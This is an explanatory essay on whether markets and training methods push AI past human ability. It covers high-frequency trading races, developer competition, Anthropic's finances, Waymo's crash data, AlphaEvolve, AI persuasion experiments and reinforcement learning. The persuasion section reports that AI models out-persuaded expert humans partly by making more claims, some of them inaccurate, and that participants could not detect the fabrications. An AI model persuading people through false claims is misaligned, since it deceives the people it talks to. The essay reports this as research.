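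Trading firms paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables, specialised chips and space on the roofs of exchanges. Some put their computers next to the exchange's own, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. This spending didn't increase the total profit available, because the profit from an outdated offer depends on how far the price has moved and how many shares are for sale. If every firm doubled its speed, roughly the same firms would make roughly the same profits. But a firm that stopped improving while its rivals continued would lose races, and rivals would profit from its own outdated offers.

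The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth a total of about £60 million a year in the UK and roughly $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from London and excludes bonds, currencies and other assets. It is also an estimate of the prize firms were racing for, and they could have spent more or less than that on the race.

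The fastest firms took part of this prize from one another. Six firms won more than 80% of the races and lost a similar share. About 32% of the value traded in races came from one of the six taking another's offer, and a further 48% from one of the six taking a slower participant's offer. Firms that make offers protect themselves against these losses by quoting slightly worse prices, so ordinary investors pay as well. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of immediate trades by 17%.

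Investors gained a lot from the change to electronic trading and much less, if anything, from the later race to trade microseconds faster. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that defenders of high-frequency trading credit it with making markets more efficient. Trading costs have fallen a great deal since people did the trading, but Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

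Exchanges could end the race by changing their rules. They now process orders one at a time, which always rewards arriving first. Aquilina and colleagues discuss an alternative in which an exchange would collect all the orders that arrive within a short interval and process them together in an auction. Being a few microseconds faster would then rarely matter, so trading firms would have little reason to pay for it. The market's rules create the incentive to go so far beyond human speed, and a regulator could remove that incentive without banning fast computers.

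Competition between AI developers is somewhat less severe than competition between trading firms. A trading firm that is slightly faster takes the whole trade, while an AI model with a 100-point lead on LM Arena still loses more than a third of its comparisons. Customers also benefit from better AI models even when every developer improves equally. If every contract-review system becomes twice as accurate, clients get fewer bad contracts, although no developer has gained on the others.

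### When competition weakens the incentive to improve

Competition also reduces prices, which can make extra ability less profitable. Gui and Dai (2026) study this in *Power Couple?*, in an extension of a model mainly about AI and renewable energy. Two developers first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Customers agree on which system is better but value quality differently, with valuations spread evenly from zero to some maximum.

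Let q₁ be the most that any customer would pay for the better system, and q₂ the most that any customer would pay for the other. The prices that result are

p₁ = 2q₁(q₁ − q₂)/(4q₁ − q₂) and p₂ = q₂(q₁ − q₂)/(4q₁ − q₂).

Both prices depend on the difference in quality, so if the systems are equally good, both prices fall to zero. The table gives an example in which the better system is worth up to $100 to a customer. The last column shows the developers' combined revenue, before costs, as a share of the total value to customers.

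| Value of the rival system (q₂) | Leader's price | Leader's revenue per potential customer | Developers' share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $50.00 | $25.00 | 67% |
| $50 | $28.57 | $16.33 | 41% |
| $90 | $6.45 | $4.16 | 10% |
| $99 | $0.66 | $0.44 | 1% |

A developer without a rival keeps two-thirds of the value. If a rival's system is only 10% worse, the two developers together keep about a tenth, and customers get the rest. Gui and Dai argue that competition can therefore lower the return to extra capability, because the developers share the market and their revenue may grow more slowly as both systems improve. Energy costs then matter more, and the developers may settle for less capable systems.

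But these price formulas weaken the incentive only for some developers. Suppose the leader faces a rival worth $90 and raises the value of its system from $100 to $110. Its revenue per potential customer rises from $4.16 to $7.90, a gain of $3.74. A monopolist would gain only $2.50 from the same improvement. If the rival instead raised its value from $90 to $95, its revenue would fall from 94 cents to 51 cents, because the two systems would be more alike and both developers would have to cut prices. Jumping ahead to $110 would raise the rival's revenue to $4.19. In this model, competition discourages a developer from almost catching up but gives it a strong reason to take the lead if it can afford to.

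Gui and Dai couldn't solve the full two-developer model algebraically, so they ran numerical experiments, in which the outcome also depended on market size. In small markets, only one developer could survive. In medium-sized markets, competition could lead at least one developer to limit its system to what the available renewable energy could power. In large markets, both kept expanding with the help of fossil fuels. Under one set of assumptions, the large-market outcome began at a market potential of about $170 billion. Gui and Dai call this plausible because AI investment in the United States reached about $286 billion in 2025. The comparison is loose because market potential in the model is what customers would pay, not what companies and their backers invest.

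The collapse in prices also depends on customers agreeing about which system is better, and they may not agree when one developer is stronger in coding and another in creative writing. A programmer might pay extra for the first developer's system and a novelist for the second's, even if the two have the same overall rating. The lasting differences in the LM Arena data therefore give developers some protection from price cuts. The model also leaves out the cost of answering each additional request, and no developer can charge less than that cost for long.

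### How much of the value developers keep

In a crowded market, developers will capture as much of the value as AI Impacts expects only if their leads last long enough. Suppose a new system for reviewing contracts costs $1 billion to develop and is worth $10 more per contract than any alternative, and its developer sells 10 million reviews a month. If the developer can charge the full $10 above its running costs, it earns $100 million a month from its lead. It makes $1.2 billion if rivals need a year to catch up, which covers the development cost, but if they need only six months, it makes $600 million and loses money.

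Rivals that give their models away add to the pressure to improve. When anyone can download and run a free model, a developer can charge only about what that model costs to run, plus the value of whatever its own model does better. Once the free model is just as good, the developer needs another improvement to restore its margin, even if its existing model is already better than any human lawyer.

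Developers' accounts give some evidence of how they are doing financially. Anthropic revealed its full finances for the first time in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express) gives the details. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but not of the half-year accounts, so the figures for 2026 are probably unaudited.

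| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.39 billion | $4.59 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.98 billion | $8.06 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Net loss | $8.31 billion | $41.97 billion | $80.75 billion |

Anthropic's net loss in 2026 is a poor guide to how the business is doing, because about $72 billion of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose because the company had become more valuable, which increased the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss is a better guide, and it fell from 184% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about 4% a year later. On Anthropic's own adjusted measure, which leaves out some costs, the company made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

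Anthropic's revenue rose to about fourteen times its level a year before, while more developers were approaching the top of LM Arena. These results are hard to reconcile with the simple idea that crowding drives prices down to nothing. Customers may have been paying for strengths that an overall rating doesn't show, as the earlier OpenRouter data on price and use suggest. The market may also have grown so fast that several developers could prosper at once. The accounts can't separate these explanations, because they combine the price of each request with the number of requests.

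Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. The owners of chips and data centres can therefore profit from competition between developers even if no developer does, much as the sellers of microwave links could profit from the race between trading firms.

The share of the value that Anthropic captured also can't be worked out from its accounts, because they don't include the benefits to its customers. A company that pays $100,000 for Claude may have saved $120,000 or $10 million. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). These companies presumably expected to gain more than they paid, though some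 of the spending may have been experimental.

Investors are betting that developers will capture much more in future. Some valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October 2026, or roughly 46 times its annual revenue at the pace of the first half of the year. The figure had been about $2 trillion a week earlier, before the company shared some of its finances with investors. Khaleej Times also reports that technology shares fell worldwide as investors began to doubt that the trillions spent on data centres and chips would pay off quickly. Companies were still raising large sums. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

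This money lets developers spend based on the gains they expect, not just their current revenue. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, enough to cover almost four years of operating costs at that year's rate with no sales. A developer with that much money can keep trying to outdo its rivals without knowing how much of the value it will keep. If investors lost confidence, developers would have to pay for new models out of sales, and Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 didn't quite cover its costs.

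## Where do commercial systems already outperform people, and what is the advantage worth?

In careful studies, AI systems have outperformed people at driving, algorithm design and persuasion. The size of their lead is a poor guide to how much money it is worth. An AI-designed scheduling rule that recovers less than 1% of Google's computing power probably saves the company many millions of dollars a year. Waymo's driverless taxis have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would, yet they belong to a division of Google's parent company that loses about $2 billion a quarter.

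### Driving

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

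| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's biggest gain was at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. The gain was much smaller for rear-end crashes, where they had 88 compared with an expected 169. In many of those, another driver may have hit the Waymo from behind, which even a perfect driver can't always prevent.

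The human baseline is the average driver on similar streets. To estimate it, Waymo's researchers use police crash records and official figures for the distance people drive, counting only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. They also count every vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total. This is fair because the human mileage includes both drivers' miles, while Waymo's mileage includes only its own cars.

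The last step corrects for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This correction widens Waymo's lead by raising the human injury rate by almost half, but even without it, Waymo would have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than people. The airbag crash figures include no such correction, and the reduction there is just as large.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies from city to city, mostly because human crash rates do, so the same cars would have a smaller advantage where people already drive safely. In San Francisco, the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.67, or 90% fewer. In Los Angeles, the benchmark is 2.49 and Waymo had 0.86, or 65% fewer.

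Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) reached similar results in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at junctions was 96% below the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and its rate was not significantly higher than the benchmark for any of the 11 types of crash. Waymo's researchers wrote the study and the company supplied the mileage, but outsiders can check the crash counts because they come from reports that every operator of driverless cars must file with the US road safety agency.

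Insurance claims are a partly separate check. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% compared with people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

The average driver is still a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If a tenth of driving accounted for half of injury crashes, the other nine-tenths would have an injury crash rate 44% below the average, and a machine that matched the average would have nearly twice the rate of those drivers. Waymo's 82% reduction would put it well ahead of them too, but nobody has the mileage data to compare it directly with sober, attentive drivers.

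Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone, and the company's data don't cover freeways or heavy snow. The cars can also get advice from a human agent in confusing situations, so their record reflects both the cars and their remote helpers.

### Why a driverless taxi may need to be safer than a person

A simple calculation with invented costs suggests that the main commercial benefit of removing the driver is saved pay, not safety. If a taxi driver costs $20 an hour and covers 15 miles in that time, including waits, a driverless car saves $1.33 a mile in pay. If the average injury crash costs $100,000, the 841 crashes that Waymo avoided were worth about 31 cents a mile. On these assumptions, a car only as safe as a person could already earn most of the gain.

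Passengers can't easily detect the difference in safety either. At the benchmark rate, a human driver has an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, and a Waymo has one about once every 1.5 million miles. Someone who takes five-mile rides would have to take tens of thousands of them to notice the difference. Passengers who choose Waymo for its safety must be relying on its reputation or its published data.

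Liability gives the company a stronger reason to exceed human safety. When people drive, the cost of crashes is spread across many drivers and their insurers. A company that runs a fleet is a potential defendant in every crash its cars have, and its sensors record what happened. If Waymo had only matched the human benchmark, it would already have been in about a thousand injury crashes, and a jury might give little weight to the fact that human drivers would have had just as many.

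A single crash can also threaten a driverless taxi company's whole business. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and regulators accused the company of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. A human taxi driver who did the same might have lost a licence, but other drivers would have kept working.

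There is a good argument for accepting a much smaller safety margin than Waymo's. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared early use of cars slightly safer than human drivers with waiting many years for much safer ones and, according to Waymo, found that early use would prevent more harm. But a company can't base its plans on that comparison alone, because the people its cars injure will know which company to sue, even if the cars also save others who never find out.

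A driverless taxi service therefore probably has to drive better than the average driver to stay in business, even though most of its savings come from not paying a driver. In other words, regulators and the public can set a reservation quality above human level. We can't tell from Waymo's record how small a margin they would accept, because its cars are so far ahead of the benchmark.

### What Waymo's lead earns

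Waymo's safety has not yet made its division of Alphabet, Other Bets, profitable. The division also includes an internet provider and other small businesses. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) gives the division's revenue as $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 8% from a year earlier. Its operating loss grew from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion.

Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week at the time, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. That comes to about 6.5 million rides in the quarter. If Waymo caused only half of the division's loss, it lost about $160 a ride. Some of that money presumably went on developing the technology and entering new cities, so the loss per ride doesn't measure the cost of running a taxi. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an analysis for investors, puts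 that cost at about $1.40 a mile, but Alphabet's accounts don't include the figures needed to check the estimate.

Growth has also been uneven. Waymo aims to provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, points out that the company reported roughly the same number of weekly rides in its first- and second-quarter reports. FutureSearch's central forecast for the fourth quarter is 750,000 a week. Investors are paying for a future business, and valued Waymo at $126 billion when it raised $16 billion in February 2026. In October it borrowed another $5 billion.

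Waymo's safety lead is probably worth much more to the cities where it operates than to Waymo, because most of the benefit of fewer crashes goes to people who never pay the company, such as pedestrians who would otherwise have been hit. A competing taxi company with human drivers doesn't have to compensate pedestrians for the extra risk, except through insurance and lawsuits.

### Algorithm design

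AlphaEvolve, developed by Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how an engineer first supplies a problem, a working program and an evaluator. The evaluator is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
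2. A large language model proposes changes to the program.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve adds promising programs and their scores to the database.

Most of the proposals can be bad, because the evaluator filters them out and the next round builds on the ones that worked. To save time, an engineer can run the slow tests only on programs that pass the easy ones. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on earlier successes, the results were clearly worse.

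Google used AlphaEvolve to decide which machine in a data centre should run each job. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, and that capacity then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short rule that gives each available machine a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to a machine with a high score. If it needs half of each resource, the score is −3. If it needs 90% of the processing power and 10% of the memory, the score is about −10, because the job would leave plenty of memory with almost no processing power to use it. The last two terms penalise this kind of mismatch.

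The baseline was the rule Google already used, which is a much harder standard than an average programmer. After introducing the new rule in all its data centres, Google found that it recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the new rule had been in use for more than a year.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip) used to train Google's Gemini models. It found a better way to divide large multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. This made the kernel 23% faster on average than one designed by experts. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, because the kernel takes up a small part of that time, probably around 5%. The search took days, compared with several months for engineers.

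### How a small margin becomes a large sum

If a company has $1 million worth of servers, a 0.7% improvement would add about $7,000 worth of capacity, which might not cover the pay of the engineer who installs it. The same improvement would add $70 million worth at a company with $10 billion worth of servers. Alphabet expected to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie, and 0.7% of that is about $1.4 billion. That figure is only a rough guide, because not all of the money buys computers and a rule for balancing processors and memory may do little for specialised AI chips.

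A new scheduling rule that only matched the existing one would have been worth nothing to Google, because Google could keep using the old rule at no extra cost. However, Google has to write new kernels for new chips, so a system that only matched its engineers' work, but did it in days instead of months, would still have been valuable.

Google first used AlphaEvolve to cut its own costs and then began selling it. The company announced a trial for selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and made the system available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

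A large percentage improvement can be worth less than a small one if it applies to a smaller operation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives the example of an early customer, the delivery company FM Logistic, whose routes became 10.4% more efficient than its previous, heavily optimised ones. This saved more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. If a kilometre costs $2, that is about $30,000 a year, a tiny amount compared with what Google could gain from its 0.7% improvement. Klarna, a payments company and another early customer, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, which could be worth far more if it trains that model often.

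All these figures come from Google, which sells the product, and outsiders can't inspect its data centres to check them. Google also chose which successes to publish, though the paper does include one less flattering detail. AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit in one of Google's chips, but other design software found the same improvement later in the process.

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are easier to verify because anyone can check them. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the answers it matched may already be the best possible. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969.

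People still do a large part of the work. *AlphaEvolve* excludes tasks that need experiments by hand, because the system depends on automatic checking. Even when a computer can score the results, people have to decide what deserves a high score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting their goals and constraints before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. The system's advantage over human engineers is therefore much greater in searching for a solution than in choosing the problem.

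Google may also struggle to charge much for the service. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free alternative that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 tests. But Google keeps the savings in its own data centres even if others copy the product.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work. The researchers don't sell persuasion software, so this evidence is more independent than Google's or Waymo's.

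In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model that tried to change their view, then rated their agreement again. They didn't know which they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

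The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to world champion debaters. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points on average across the three experiments.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
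| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The experts had good reasons to try hard. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Even the best individual persuader in the first two experiments had a smaller estimated effect than the AI average.

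Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They trailed the AI models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points afterwards, but their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Slowing the AI down made a much bigger difference. The models normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. The AI's advantage in quality therefore seems to come largely from its speed, which lets it fit more arguments into one conversation.

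The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. Unlike a bad program, which fails its test, a false claim can persuade the customer, so the market may not reward honesty.

### A test with real donations

Changing someone's answer on a survey is much easier than getting them to donate money. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to an AI model about an unrelated subject. The canvassers' company had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

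Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the unrelated conversation, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

Lower costs add to the AI's advantage. A canvasser on £15 an hour is paid £2.50 for a ten-minute conversation, while the AI's side of the same conversation probably costs a few pence. A charity would therefore have reason to buy the AI even if it raised only as much as a canvasser, and the higher donations are a further gain.

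The advantage may be smaller outside the experiment. The participants were paid and usually kept talking for ten minutes or more, which few people would do with an unknown charity. The canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voice and appearance as they would on a doorstep, and they couldn't paste in prepared answers. A £1 bonus is also very different from a monthly gift out of someone's salary. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test experienced salespeople or politicians, who might do better.

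The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. After about four and a half months, the donation experiment no longer had a detectable effect on how much people gave. The fading matters less to a seller than to a political movement, because a customer who signs a two-year contract is still bound by it after the enthusiasm fades.

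### Who benefits from better persuasion

The person being persuaded usually doesn't pay for the persuasion. Suppose a broadband company earns £100 from each household that switches to it. Its staff persuade 50 out of every 1,000 people they contact, and an AI persuades 80. The AI is worth an extra £3,000 per 1,000 conversations, even if the new contract is no better than the old one, or is worse for some households. Rivals then have a reason to buy a persuasive AI too, and each company may have to keep paying for better versions to avoid losing customers, much like the firms in high-frequency trading.

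Persuasion can also help the person being persuaded. Someone who gives money to Save the Children may be glad they did, and a patient may benefit from being convinced to take their medicine. But how much a seller will pay for persuasion depends on what it earns them, whether or not the other person gains. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades, not what companies pay for it, so the size of this market is still uncertain. They do cite reports that political campaigns already use AI for text conversations with voters.

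### What the three cases share

In each case, people can measure the result, such as whether a car crashes, how long a program takes to run, or how much a donor gives. Developers can therefore tell whether a new version is better, and customers have some evidence that they are paying for a real improvement. Researchers also find it easiest to compare machines with people on such tasks, so these successes are not a fair sample of all paid work.

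The same system also repeats its task a very large number of times. Waymo's cars share their software, one scheduling rule places jobs throughout Google's data centres, and one language model can run thousands of conversations with donors at once. A small advantage each time therefore adds up, but not in work done only a few times, such as planning a particular merger.

None of the three systems does the whole job that its task is part of. People advise Waymo's cars in unusual situations, decide what AlphaEvolve should optimise, and choose the cause and the strategy for the AI fundraiser. The developers could sell a useful product without automating those parts, so the money they earned is much stronger evidence of demand for better performance at specific tasks than of demand for a machine that could run the taxi company, the engineering department or the charity.

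## Why would training carry a system past human ability?

However much customers would pay for a system, developers can only build it if they know how. Current training methods take AI far past human ability at tasks a computer can score, such as games and much of mathematics. They work less well on tasks where it takes a lot of time or money to tell whether the work is good.

### From physically possible to practically achievable

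AI Impacts uses the first seven steps of its argument to show that people could build superhuman AI. Step 1 is that a physical system can reach human level, because the brains of the whole population, taken together, already do. The step counts everyone's brains because no single person can do every job. Step 2 is that nobody knows of a reason why brains should be near the limit of possible intelligence, although people are near the limit at a few tasks. Step 3 lists advantages that machines have. A neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second, while a chip can run two billion cycles in that time, and a computer can fill a warehouse, while a brain must fit inside a skull. Step 4 is the conclusion that superhuman AI is physically possible.

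Step 5 is the claim that people could therefore build it on purpose. Step 6 is that existing AI already does many human-like things, such as recognising images, so matching people probably doesn't require completely different methods. Step 7 is the conclusion that superhuman AI is feasible.

Step 5 is the weakest, and AI Impacts itself gives two examples of things that are possible but not achievable. The water at Niagara Falls fell in one exact pattern over the last ten minutes, but nobody could make it fall that way again. A hash function scrambles data into a short code, and an input that produces a given code may well exist, but finding it can be hopeless. AI Impacts thinks such goals fail because nobody can turn them into usable instructions, or because the instructions are too delicate to carry out. It thinks neither problem applies to intelligence, but gives almost no argument for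 this.

The hash function is the more worrying comparison because "a machine that does science better than any person" also describes something only by its results, and nobody can write down a program that fits the description. But a wrong guess at a hash input gives no hint about how to improve it, while a researcher can tell a bad chess program from a slightly less bad one, and training builds on millions of such small improvements. Step 5 is therefore fairly convincing for tasks where small improvements are easy to measure, and less convincing for other tasks.

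### Learning from human examples

Language models start by imitating text that people wrote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how far imitation can go by training models on written records of chess games. In each training step, the model reads the start of a game and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training program then adjusts the model to make the player's actual choice slightly more probable.

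A model that imitates its teachers learns their mistakes along with their good moves. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and 15% make each of four mistakes. A model that imitates these players exactly will also find the best move only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an exact imitator can't outperform its best teacher, because its results are an average of the teachers' results.

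However, a developer can make the model favour its most probable move, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's probability rises from 40% to 64%, and at temperatures near zero it rises to almost 100%. This is in effect a vote among the players, and the best move wins because their mistakes are all different.

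Two models, one trained on games by chess players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, both reached a rating of about 1500 at a very low sampling temperature. But a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues connect this to a lack of variety in the data. If most players make the same mistake, voting makes the model repeat it every time. A rating of 1500 is also only about average, and the best human player has reached 2882.

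A model trained to imitate people can also pool their knowledge. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on text by simulated experts writing about fictional people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, but with 100 experts the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The errors were random, so the experts rarely agreed on a wrong answer.

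Real people often share misconceptions, so a model may need to rely on those who know the subject. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this can work only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well each expert answers a question, g is the share of the text on that question that each one writes, and E is the average over all questions. In other words, lawyers need to write most of the text about law. A model may also combine facts that no single expert knows together, such as a point of law and a point of cryptography.

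Pooling many people's knowledge helps explain why a chatbot can discuss more subjects than any one person. But a client with a legal question will compare it with a lawyer, and imitation alone does little to help a developer build a system that outperforms the best lawyers.

### Learning from results

A system that learns from its own successes and failures doesn't need human examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), it had trained by first imitating 100,000 games by strong amateurs and then playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules and beat the original 100 to 0 after three days of training, as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports.

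A later version, AlphaZero, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its training cycle has these steps:

1. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. A search uses those estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
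4. Training adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the moves the search chose, and its forecasts come closer to the actual result.

The next search then starts from better guesses. Human play has no part in this cycle, so there is no reason for training to slow down at human level, and the program always has an opponent of its own strength. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. The same method worked for all three games, but each network was trained for only one. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

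Language models can learn from results too, if a program can check their answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a model that had already learned from large amounts of text. They gave it problems with known answers and let it write several solutions to each. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, and training made the steps of the successful solutions more probable. In its basic form, the method scores attempt i by

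A_i = (r_i − m)/s,

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of r across the attempts. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, none of them stands out and the model learns nothing from the problem. Imitation is still valuable as a starting point, because it makes the first successes possible.

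The model's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average competitor's score but below the best. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* mentions that Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, was one of nine competitors out of 8,586 who got full marks in his year. OpenAI's models have since got full marks too.

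Guo and colleagues argue that models which copy human reasoning are "inherently capped" by the examples they copy. The chess experiments show that this claim is slightly too strong, but learning from results clearly went further than copying. The gains were mostly in skills that a program could check. During one stage of training focused on reasoning, a version of the model improved from 59% to 74% on the mathematics contest. On two tests of how well people would like its answers to general requests, its score rose from 50% to 56% on one and fell from 77% to 73% on the other.

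*Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in fixing software bugs. Models that imitate programmers make small, human-looking changes that don't reliably work. Models that learn only from whether the fix works are right more often, but their training doesn't reward writing it the way a person would. A company whose staff have to maintain the code may want fixes that work and also look like a person wrote them.

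### How long machines took to pass the best people

If human level were a natural barrier, progress should slow near it. AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to cross the human range at several tasks, including chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020) and Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020).

| Task | Range crossed | Years |
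|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best person | about 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than the best person | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best person | more than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | about 21 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006 as the year programs overtook people. That year the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, while Kasparov, the highest-rated person, had 2851. The best program's rating rose about 43 points a year from 1957, when it was around 800, to 2006, and about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, when it reached 3558. The trend did not visibly change at human level. However, the early figures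 are poor, and ratings for people and machines come from different lists, so the two rates may be similar partly by chance.

Progress can also stop because a game has been solved. Grace (2020) ends the superhuman range for English draughts in 2007, by which time researchers had worked out perfect play. The only improvement left was to beat weaker players more reliably.

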